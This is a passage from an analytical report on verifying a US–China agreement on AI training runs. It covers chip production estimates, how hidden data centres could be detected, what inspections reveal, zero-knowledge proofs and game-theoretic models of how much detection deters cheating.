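Huawei's output is still small. Its 1.5 million chips are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's production, and Epoch AI expects the gap to persist until at least 2030. Many of the chips also contain foreign parts from stockpiles that are running out. Huawei cannot close the overall gap with the United States at this level of production, but about 17,000 of its chips, or 1.1% of the year's output, would be enough to equip a secret site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s.

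Outsiders do not know Huawei's production that precisely. Epoch AI's central estimate is just under 4% of Nvidia's output, but its range reaches 6%, a difference of roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents. One reason is that factories discard faulty dies. If a factory reported that 45 in every 100 dies worked when 50 did, it would have 11% more chips than it declared. Foreign monitors would need to see both the good chips and the rejects, inside factories that China considers strategically vital. Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include inspections of chip factories.

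Secret chip factories are a more distant concern. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide. In their worst case, governments could halt production at any factory that monitors could not track. But they assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Halting chip production would also be an extreme way to enforce a pledge that only requires states to declare their training runs.

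### Satellites and electricity records

A state can search for undeclared data centres without a register or its rival's permission. Satellites are the best-known example of national technical means, a state's own methods of observing others. Wasil and colleagues note that the IAEA already uses satellite images to check what states report and to plan inspections. They propose looking for data centres in visible light and infrared, since chips give off a lot of heat.

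Koopmanschap and Barten find that cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and might occupy a building of only 2,000 square metres, but it usually needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building is unusual. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment that looks much like a hotel's or a hospital's. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the time each site would need to complete a 10^26 FLOP run at 40% utilisation. Its counts of data centres come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim.

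| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | What could reveal it from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 290 days | Large cooling plant on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | Cooling units common on commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

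The best evidence on satellite detection that Koopmanschap and Barten cite comes from an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish how often such a program misses small data centres, since one that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many large sites were in the sample, or how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centres.

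The false-alarm rate matters when searching a whole country. If a program examined 50,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to work through 500 false alarms to find perhaps one hidden site.

The 10 MW limit suits the pledge in the example, because sites small enough to escape notice would take a long time to complete an undeclared run. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits, under which even a site with 100 H100s could be enough for a serious violation.

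Satellites can detect a data centre's power use and heat, but the computing speed available for a training run also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia needs 170 MW for computing equipment equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2, an American site with much newer chips, imply about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 21 MW with Huawei's chips but less than 9 MW with those at Colossus 2.

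Newer chips will continue to shrink the site needed for a given training run. Nvidia claims that its latest generation, Rubin, delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the one before. Customers often achieve less than chip makers claim, but even twice the performance per megawatt would let a 10 MW site complete the 10^26 FLOP run in about four months. A state that relied on satellites would have to reconsider the 10 MW limit with each new generation of chips.

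Public researchers have mapped many large data centres. Epoch AI now covers 96 of them, using satellite images, building permits and company documents. The five largest alone hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more compute than Koopmanschap and Barten reported for all identified sites, which they put at 15% of the world's stock, though the stock has since grown too. Most of the sites are in the United States, where permits and local news help researchers find them. Epoch AI acknowledged in a statement quoted by 404 Media that it would miss obscure sites, and that many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute.

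Electricity records can also help reveal a data centre, because its demand stays high and steady while most commercial buildings use much less power at night. Wasil and colleagues suggest that analysts could also convert a site's energy use into a rough estimate of the operations it performs. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of them drawing up to 500 MW. To get the records, a foreign government would need either the electricity company's cooperation or spies. The records are most useful for checking buildings already identified in satellite images.

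### Intelligence and insiders

People who build, supply or work in a secret data centre can reveal information that satellite images don't show. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves hardware vendors and cooling technicians as well as AI researchers. Some of these people may understand what the building is for without sharing the government's reasons for hiding it. Scher and colleagues treat interviews with them only as a supplement to other evidence. However, Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector.

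Wasil and colleagues propose secure reporting channels, legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct. That programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people helped expose the bank Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in rewards. These rewards depend on a regulator that can fine the offender. A fine would be hard to collect from a foreign state, so a rival state would probably have to pay the informant itself and offer them a safe place to live.

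Trade and financial records can also direct investigators to a particular company or port. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the mismatch proves nothing by itself, but it is large enough to justify a closer look. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could reveal chip rentals and unusual hiring. He distinguishes watching organisations already under suspicion from discovering unknown ones, where investigators must first work out who might attempt a secret project.

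Scher expects secret AI projects to be harder to find than past weapons programmes. Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium and large industrial plants, whereas the only notable physical traces of AI research are chips and data centres, and it may need relatively few of them. Smaller sites also have fewer potential informants. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are.

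### Sites hidden on purpose

All these estimates are less reliable if a state deliberately conceals a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. At the upper end, this uncertainty is a serious gap for the states in the example, because a site of that size could finish an undeclared run in about a month.

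Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have little evidence. Their 10,000 figure rests on one analysis using public information, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but does not establish the smallest site anyone could find. They also say that there is little research on deliberate concealment and that the range of possible outcomes is wide. Their conclusion that detection is the weakest part of verification seems sound, because every signal they examine is weaker at smaller sites, but the 10,000 figure deserves much less confidence.

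That estimate may understate what governments can find, because they have better satellites than the public, can intercept communications and can recruit informants. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which American officials said they had known about for years. Intelligence services also make mistakes. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British officials claimed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. A government presenting secret evidence about a hidden data centre would face doubts because of that history, especially if it refused to reveal its sources.

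Several weak signals can also be much stronger together, which Wasil and colleagues compare to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. Suppose analysts begin with a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain building is a hidden data centre. Its cooling plant is 20 times as common among data centres as among similar buildings, its steady electricity use 10 times, and a suspicious shipment to its owner 5 times. If the clues are independent, analysts can multiply the odds by all three figures:

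(1 / 999) × 20 × 10 × 5 ≈ 1

Odds of about 1 correspond to a probability of about 50%, although no single clue would have raised the probability above 2%. But real clues are rarely independent. A factory that runs day and night needs both steady power and large cooling equipment, so once analysts have seen the cooling equipment, the electricity records add less than the calculation assumes. A shipment record or an informant would add more, because neither depends on what the building looks like or how it uses power.

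Even a good estimate of this kind would leave the building's purpose uncertain until somebody went inside. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and six of them provide for challenge inspections, in which inspectors can demand access to a suspicious site. The pledge in the example has no such provision, so if a state suspected a hidden data centre and asked to visit, its rival could refuse without breaking the pledge.

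## What inspections give away

A government that keeps inspectors out of a building may be hiding a breach or protecting a secret that the agreement allows it to keep. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to Iraq's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether the programmes had ended, and that doubt contributed to the war of 2003.

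### Why rivals can both want a deal and fail to reach one

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should often prefer an agreement that leaves them equally secure at lower cost. The usual explanation for the rarity of such agreements is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival look, so there must be some reason why it doesn't. Their argument runs as follows:

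1. A state accepts limits only if it can see well enough whether its rival is complying.
2. It can watch some weapons from outside, but for others it needs its rival's cooperation.
3. The access that shows compliance also shows other things, such as how to attack a base.
4. The inspecting state might gain more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal, and it cannot credibly promise not to.
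5. If deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely give, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer restraint.

The first premise sets a minimum level of monitoring. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, a state will not cheat if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the deal creates, which the cheat would lose. G is what successful cheating gains compared with getting caught, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 0.2, S is 3, G is 10 and k is 0.5, monitors need to catch at least 38% of attempts. If G rises to 14, they need to catch at least 71%.

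The fourth premise limits how much access the inspected state can safely allow. If that much access catches at most 60% of attempts, the first deal is possible but the second is not. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

The history Coe and Vaynman present fits their argument. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreements of the period limited battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception. It was reached only in a second round of talks, after the two governments had come to see inspections as less dangerous. However, Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and their model assumes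 that monitoring never leads to an honest state being accused of cheating. Compute inspectors would sometimes wrongly accuse a state, for instance when an operator runs its chips inefficiently.

Hiding a training run that the pledge allows gains the two states in the running example less than a forbidden head start would, so G is smaller and they can manage with less access. A ban requires more access. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would pass all its monitoring data and inspection results to both the United States and China, so that each could judge compliance for itself. This makes sense if the main fear is a secret superintelligence, but both governments would have to accept a great deal of exposure.

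### How data centres compare with missiles and vaccines

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation. The effect depends on how easily outsiders can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is deeply embedded, a closer look exposes more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

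Missile silos do well on both variables because they are large, fixed and useless for anything else. Biotechnology does badly. Daley, who applies the two variables to it, writes that a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and that the factory around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

Daley places AI data centres uneasily between the two. A large one is easy to recognise, but its chips look the same whether they are training an undeclared model or answering customers. Data centres are also about as deeply embedded in civilian industry as biotechnology, since one cluster may serve researchers, businesses, spies and soldiers. The pledge in the example avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't distinguish between civilian and military purposes, so an inspector only has to find out how large a run was and whether the state declared it.

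Coe and Vaynman add that inspections are less dangerous for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites, because outsiders already know more about it and inspections reveal less. By that reasoning, China would lose more military and political secrecy than the United States, where permits and local news already document data centres. But American companies would have more commercial secrets to protect, as long as they lead.

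### What a compute inspector could learn

The methods that inspectors might use at a declared site all produce more information than the pledge requires.

| Evidence | What it shows about the pledge | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether the declared runs were possible | How much compute the state could mobilise, and where |
| Power readings | When the chips were busy | The rhythm of experiments, including failures and restarts |
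| Network traffic | Whether the chips were working on one large job | How the developer divides a model among chips, and where the bottlenecks are |
| Training transcript | Whether the run took place as declared | The model's design, code and data |
| Staff interviews | Whether engineers confirm the declaration | Who works on military projects |

Even dull facts become revealing in combination. The site in the earlier example declared a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose an inspector also notices that each saved copy of the model takes up 12 terabytes, which suggests about a trillion parameters. Dividing the declared total by six operations per parameter gives about 33 trillion tokens of training data. The inspector now knows roughly how the developer balanced the size of its model against the amount of data, a choice that developers often keep secret, without having seen a line of code. (The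 sum would need adjusting for a design that uses only some of its parameters at a time.)

Governments would worry about what changes in computing activity could reveal to inspectors. If a site stopped serving customers and put all 100,000 of its chips on one job within a day, the inspecting state would learn how fast its rival could mobilise in a crisis. A burst of unexplained work during a military exercise might show which commercial data centres the armed forces rely on.

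A state in the lead may have the most to lose. Daley argues that mutual warning appeals to rivals who expect a small lead to be temporary. A state that thinks its lead could become permanent has little reason to join, because warning the other side would weaken its advantage.

### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have faced a more acute version of this problem. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which was similar enough that the Soviets could have passed off an SS-20 as one. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the closed canister.

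Britain and Norway went further in a joint project that began in 2007. A state that promises to dismantle warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help other countries build nuclear weapons, so it could not show Norwegian inspectors how its warheads work. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the two countries swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed hosts, British officials played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source replaced the plutonium inside a mock weapon.

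Radiation from a real warhead would reveal details of its design. The two countries therefore developed an information barrier, a detector whose electronics compare the reading with agreed criteria and show only a green or a red light. The hosts had to be sure that the detector could not record or transmit the reading, and the inspectors had to be sure that it would not show green for everything. Both sides helped design the detector and kept it simple enough to examine.

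The barrier could confirm that an object met the criteria, but inspectors still needed other evidence that the host had not presented a convincing fake or kept more warheads elsewhere. The same limit applies to AI. Compute inspectors also have a further problem because developers constantly change how they train models, while the radiation from plutonium stays the same from year to year. Any device that checks training will therefore need regular updates, and both governments must examine each one.

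### Proving that a rule was kept, and nothing more

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing why. It serves the same purpose as the information barrier, but uses mathematics instead of a sealed box.

A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind verifier who doubts that they differ. The verifier hides the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, the prover could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the verifier is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

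Cryptographers can do the same for computer programs, so a developer could in principle prove that a run used a certain amount of compute without revealing the model. The obstacle is the amount of computation the proof requires. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reviews what existing systems can do. One takes just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model of 13 billion parameters, and a training run needs millions of passes through much larger models. The paper also cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. At that ratio, the same 100,000 H100s would need about 40,000 years to prove the 29-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

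Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a different design could avoid most of that cost:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its data and its starting parameters.
2. During training, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a network tap belonging to the inspectors hashes the traffic between servers.
3. Inspectors choose some steps at random. The developer repeats those steps in private and produces a zero-knowledge proof that they match the published hashes.

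This is the random re-running described earlier, but without a trusted building where inspectors handle the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of that cost comes from making the calculations exactly repeatable, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6 to 8.2%. The figure for a full-sized run is a projection and excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

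They expect a working demonstration in about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Those are large gaps, since many leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models. The design also does not monitor traffic between chips inside a server.

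Proofs about finished models are closer to practical use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, calls real-time proofs of a leading model's answers increasingly plausible in the coming years. Such a proof can show which model produced an answer, but not how much compute went into training it.

Confidential computing, the chip feature that hides data and programs from whoever runs the machine, slows computation much less. It slowed typical language-model queries on a single H100 by less than 7% in tests that the cloud company Phala Network published in 2024. Training across thousands of chips is harder because data keeps moving between them. According to the workshop report, current versions are generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, which take up several terabytes of memory.

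The protection also depends on the chip's maker and the physical security of the site. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to protect state secrets if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Zero-knowledge proofs require much less trust in hardware, but they still take too much computation to be practical for large training runs.

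Cruder instruments may help in the meantime. The workshop report notes that power sensors give only a rough picture of what chips are doing, and that this can be an advantage between rivals. Hourly averages would hide the second-by-second pattern from which an expert might infer a training run's design, but would still show if a third of a site's chips ran for three months. The states would have less certainty, however, because hourly averages cannot distinguish an efficient operator from an inefficient one.

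### Whether better analysis helps or hurts

Daley doubts that technology will remove the trade-off. The same analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A series of certificates might reveal how often a laboratory runs large experiments, and records of idle chips might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn in ten years from data the rival stores today.

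He describes a loop in which a state that fears exposure releases less data, so its rival becomes less certain of compliance and asks for more access, which makes the state more afraid. Better analysis can therefore make agreement harder, even though it makes detection easier.

Harack is more hopeful. Human inspectors notice and remember whatever they see, but both sides can examine a program's code and confirm that it keeps and sends only what the check requires. He points to the pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the parties could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organisations, and each organisation's data stayed hidden from the others. He believes this approach could be used at scale today, at least for commercial models. However, the parties to that pilot wanted it to succeed, and none was a rival state with physical control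 of the chips.

The disagreement looks smaller when we count how much information the rival would receive. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If 50 sites each answered one question a quarter, the rival would receive at most 200 bits a year, and no future AI system could extract more than that from the answers themselves. Power meters on the 12,500 servers in the earlier example, each recording a 16-bit number every second, would produce about two gigabytes a day. Daley's warning therefore applies fully to the meter readings but only weakly to the answers.

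Even one bit of information can matter a great deal if it reveals that a secret military run is under way. The timing of an answer also reveals information, which the states could avoid by answering only on fixed dates. But if they answered every quarter, a 29-day run could end two months before the next answer was due.

A bigger difficulty arises when a site fails a check. Inspectors will want to know why, and an honest operator may have to open its records to clear itself. If 5% of checks wrongly failed, 50 sites would face about ten such investigations a year. The states would do well to agree in advance on what inspectors may ask for in an investigation, since the secrecy of the initial check won't protect the operator's records by then.

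Daley proposes a remedy he calls filterability. The method of inspection should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that it does not show that a whole system of inspections could withstand a hostile state. Checks that each leak little may still reveal a good deal together, especially when combined with satellite images and job advertisements.

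None of these techniques helps much with an undeclared building. The pledge allows a state to run a secret data centre for intelligence analysis, as long as it doesn't train a model above the threshold there. If inspectors gained the right to visit suspicious sites, they could quickly confirm that such a building was full of AI chips. But to find out what the chips had done, they would have to examine some of the state's most sensitive work.

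### Back doors and distrust

An inspected state has to worry about the equipment as well as the inspectors. A device supplied by a rival might contain a back door, a hidden feature that lets the rival copy data or disable the machines. Back doors are hard to detect because the device could behave normally until it receives a secret signal.

Both governments already act on this fear. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. In 2022 the United States barred new Huawei telecommunications equipment from its market on national security grounds. A treaty that required American monitoring hardware in Chinese data centres, or Chinese hardware in American ones, would face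 the same suspicion from the start.

Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, raises a related objection to standards. He argues that American institutions wrote most of the tests for dangerous AI with American products in mind, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" also serve to shut out competitors. He concedes that Washington has equally little reason to rely on a safety pledge that no outsider can check. He concludes that the two countries should build means of proof first and let trust follow, with scientists from both designing the tests together. Western researchers propose something similar, which suggests that the main dispute would be over who builds and controls the system.

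One way to reduce the danger is to use openly published designs, as Shavit suggested for the security components of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) applies the idea to a small security processor beside the AI chip that would count operations and erase its own secret keys if someone broke into it. Publishing a design does not prove that a factory followed it, so inspectors would still have to take some devices apart.

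Another approach is to avoid relying on any single machine. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. Redundant machines would run the same check and compare results. If each side trusted at least one machine, a back door in another could not falsify the result unnoticed. Physical barriers would have to stop a compromised machine from sending secrets out. The paper proposes switching to zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

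Building such equipment together carries its own risks. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a partner might plant a back door in shared infrastructure or pick up sensitive knowledge. They still conclude that verification may be among the safer subjects for rivals to study together, citing the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The experiment helped the two governments settle their long dispute over yields.

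## Detection, deterrence and the response to a breach

Because inspections expose secrets, a state will want to accept no more of them than it takes to deter its rival from cheating. The amount of inspection needed depends on what the rival could gain from a breach and what it would lose if the breach were discovered in time.

### The temptation to cheat

Game theorists call this kind of problem a prisoners' dilemma. Each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if they had kept their word. Gan applies this idea to the mutual pause in AI development described earlier, which each government can keep or secretly break. The table shows what a country gets in each case, on an arbitrary scale.

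| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If the rival pauses, a country gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If the rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Without monitoring, both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

To get these numbers, Gan values a country's survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. In a mutual pause, each country expects half the control, with a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and costs of 0.2, so it gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. In a race, each still expects half the control, but the chance of catastrophe rises to 40% and the costs to 0.8, which gives 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A country that advances alone gets full control, with a 20% chance of catastrophe and the same costs as in a race, which gives 0.8 ×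 (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan says his values for survival and control are not based on evidence.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose that a country restarts its own programme if it discovers a breach in time. Both countries are then back in the race, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the chance of discovery in time, a country gains nothing by cheating when:

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

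Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection, p, reaches 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. This threshold is fairly low because the cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7. But at that threshold, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence this weak would do little to reassure a country whose survival might depend on the outcome.

In Gan's model, evidence of a breach turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a response window of w months, the chance of at least one finding is:

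p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of detection requires about 0.032 findings a month, so a breach would last 31 months on average before anyone found it. Monitoring also costs money. In the example, each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, and pays 27 times the number of findings per month. It will therefore pay for at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056, findings a month, which gives a 49% chance of detection over 12 months.

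A cautious government might want to limit a cheat's chance of success to 10%. That would take a detection rate of ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19 findings a month, which is about 3.5 times the rate either country would pay for. Monitoring at that rate would cost each country 5.2, more than twice what the pause is worth to it. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% to make this level of safety affordable.

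States can also make up for weak detection with a harsher response. If a state caught cheating ends up with payoff x, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − x). The last column applies this formula to four values of x, of which only 1.0 comes from Gan.

| What happens to a cheat who is caught | Payoff x | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| It loses its chips as well as the pause | 0 | 22% |
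| Its rival restarts and they race | 1.0 | 32% |
| It suffers moderate sanctions but keeps much of its lead | 2.0 | 58% |
| It suffers little more than criticism | 2.4 | 88% |

A modest pledge, such as the reporting pledge in the running example, needs weaker checks because a state gains less by breaking it. But governments also have less reason to pay for those checks, because the pledge is worth less to them. Suppose each state gets 1.0 with no pledge, 1.5 if both keep it, and 1.6 if it hides its training runs. A 17% chance of detection would then deter cheating. But each state would gain only 0.5 from the pledge, so at Gan's prices it would pay for no more than a 20% chance of detection over a year.

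### Why the response window shrinks

The 12-month window comes from how long the weaker country would need to catch up. Gan assumes that it starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or picking up ideas from the leader. At first, diffusion provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the weaker country has less left to copy as it gets closer, so its progress slows and it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

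In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it takes to catch up is:

ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. With δ at 13% and u at 3.9, the answer is 12 months.

Both countries keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year, but that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. A secret programme started after a year of pause would therefore have twice the research capacity of one started when the pause began. This halves u and cuts the time to catch up to about 8 months in the simplified formula, or 8.6 months in the full model. The follower's models have not improved since the pause began, so the leader sees the same gap as before, but it has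 less time to respond to a breach.

A shorter window requires more frequent findings for the same chance of detection. The table shows the effect in the example. The last column extends Gan's calculation to a government that wants to limit a cheat's chance of success to 10%.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Would both countries pay? | Findings a month needed to hold success to 10% |
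|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes | 0.27 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No | 0.40 |

The countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings a month, which is enough to deter cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The window falls to that length after 18.9 months. From then on, monitors could still deter a breach, but both governments would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

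How long the agreement would hold is sensitive to the inputs. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after a finding, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9. The result would be the same if compute doubled every three months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause, and doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start.

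Closely matched rivals have less time to detect and respond to a breach. A follower that started six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the baseline cost, no agreement would be possible. Gan's standard follower is much weaker and does its own research only as fast as a country with 1.7% of the leader's compute.

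China probably has more than that. According to the Epoch AI figures given earlier, Chinese companies owned about 7% as much AI compute as the five largest American owners at the end of 2025. In the model, 7% of the compute gives about 27% of the research speed. In Gan's variant with a follower of that strength, cooperation lasts only eight months. This comparison is rough because it ignores chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and assumes both countries devote the same share of their chips to research.

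Gan suggests several ways to extend an agreement. The countries could demand faster detection as the pause goes on, or schedule an earlier end to it. They could also promise to do equal amounts of safety research and verify that too, which makes the pause more valuable to both and, in the example, extends cooperation to month 25.5. The model also implies that the window would stop shrinking if the countries agreed to stop adding chips, though Gan doesn't work through this remedy. The countries would then have to verify a ban on new chips as well.

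### How far to trust the model

Gan's results come from a single working paper with illustrative payoffs and costs. He presents the dates as conditional on those inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more reliable than the dates, because more chips will shorten a secret programme under almost any assumptions. But several simplifications affect how well the results apply to a real agreement.

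In the model, findings are always true and public, but real monitors would sometimes accuse an honest country. If they had a 1% chance of doing so each month, the chance of at least one false accusation during a three-year pause would be 30%, and each could restart the race even though the accused country had complied. A government that tried to avoid this by demanding stronger evidence would catch fewer real breaches.

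The model leaves out the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because monitoring in it costs money but reveals no secrets. If each country valued the secrets it exposed at 0.5, it would pay for at most 0.037 findings a month, and the agreement would last just under six months instead of 18.9.

A breach also counts as a success as soon as the follower overtakes the paused leader, even if the leader later regains the lead. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and the leader stays paused for the full three years. The follower gets ahead, but after restarting, the leader is still the first to build AI that outperforms the top human experts, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore helps the follower in this example only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance to disable its rival's computer networks.

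The threat to restart the race can also fail. It is credible in the example because the wronged country gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting. But in Gan's technical scenario, which he took from researchers who consider a race far more dangerous, an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let its rival cheat than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach at first. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race easier to survive, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Governments that take the danger most seriously may therefore find it hardest to threaten a race credibly.

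Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Gan considers a single round of decisions, but real governments would deal with each other repeatedly, and cheating on one agreement could lose them future ones. Even so, enough monitoring makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Racing remains a stable outcome in the model, because a government that expects its rival to cheat does best by cheating too.

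### Six years from detection to outcome

In the model, a country responds as soon as it can after a finding. The United States took much longer to resolve two of its best-known disputes over arms treaties with Moscow.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union could build new early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland might help to guide a forbidden nationwide missile defence. In mid-1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track satellites, a use the treaty allowed.

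The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a probable violation in January 1984. Discussions in the treaty's joint commission did not settle the matter. The Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the radar site in September 1987 and stopped construction soon afterwards. In September 1989 it promised to dismantle the radar, and a month later Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

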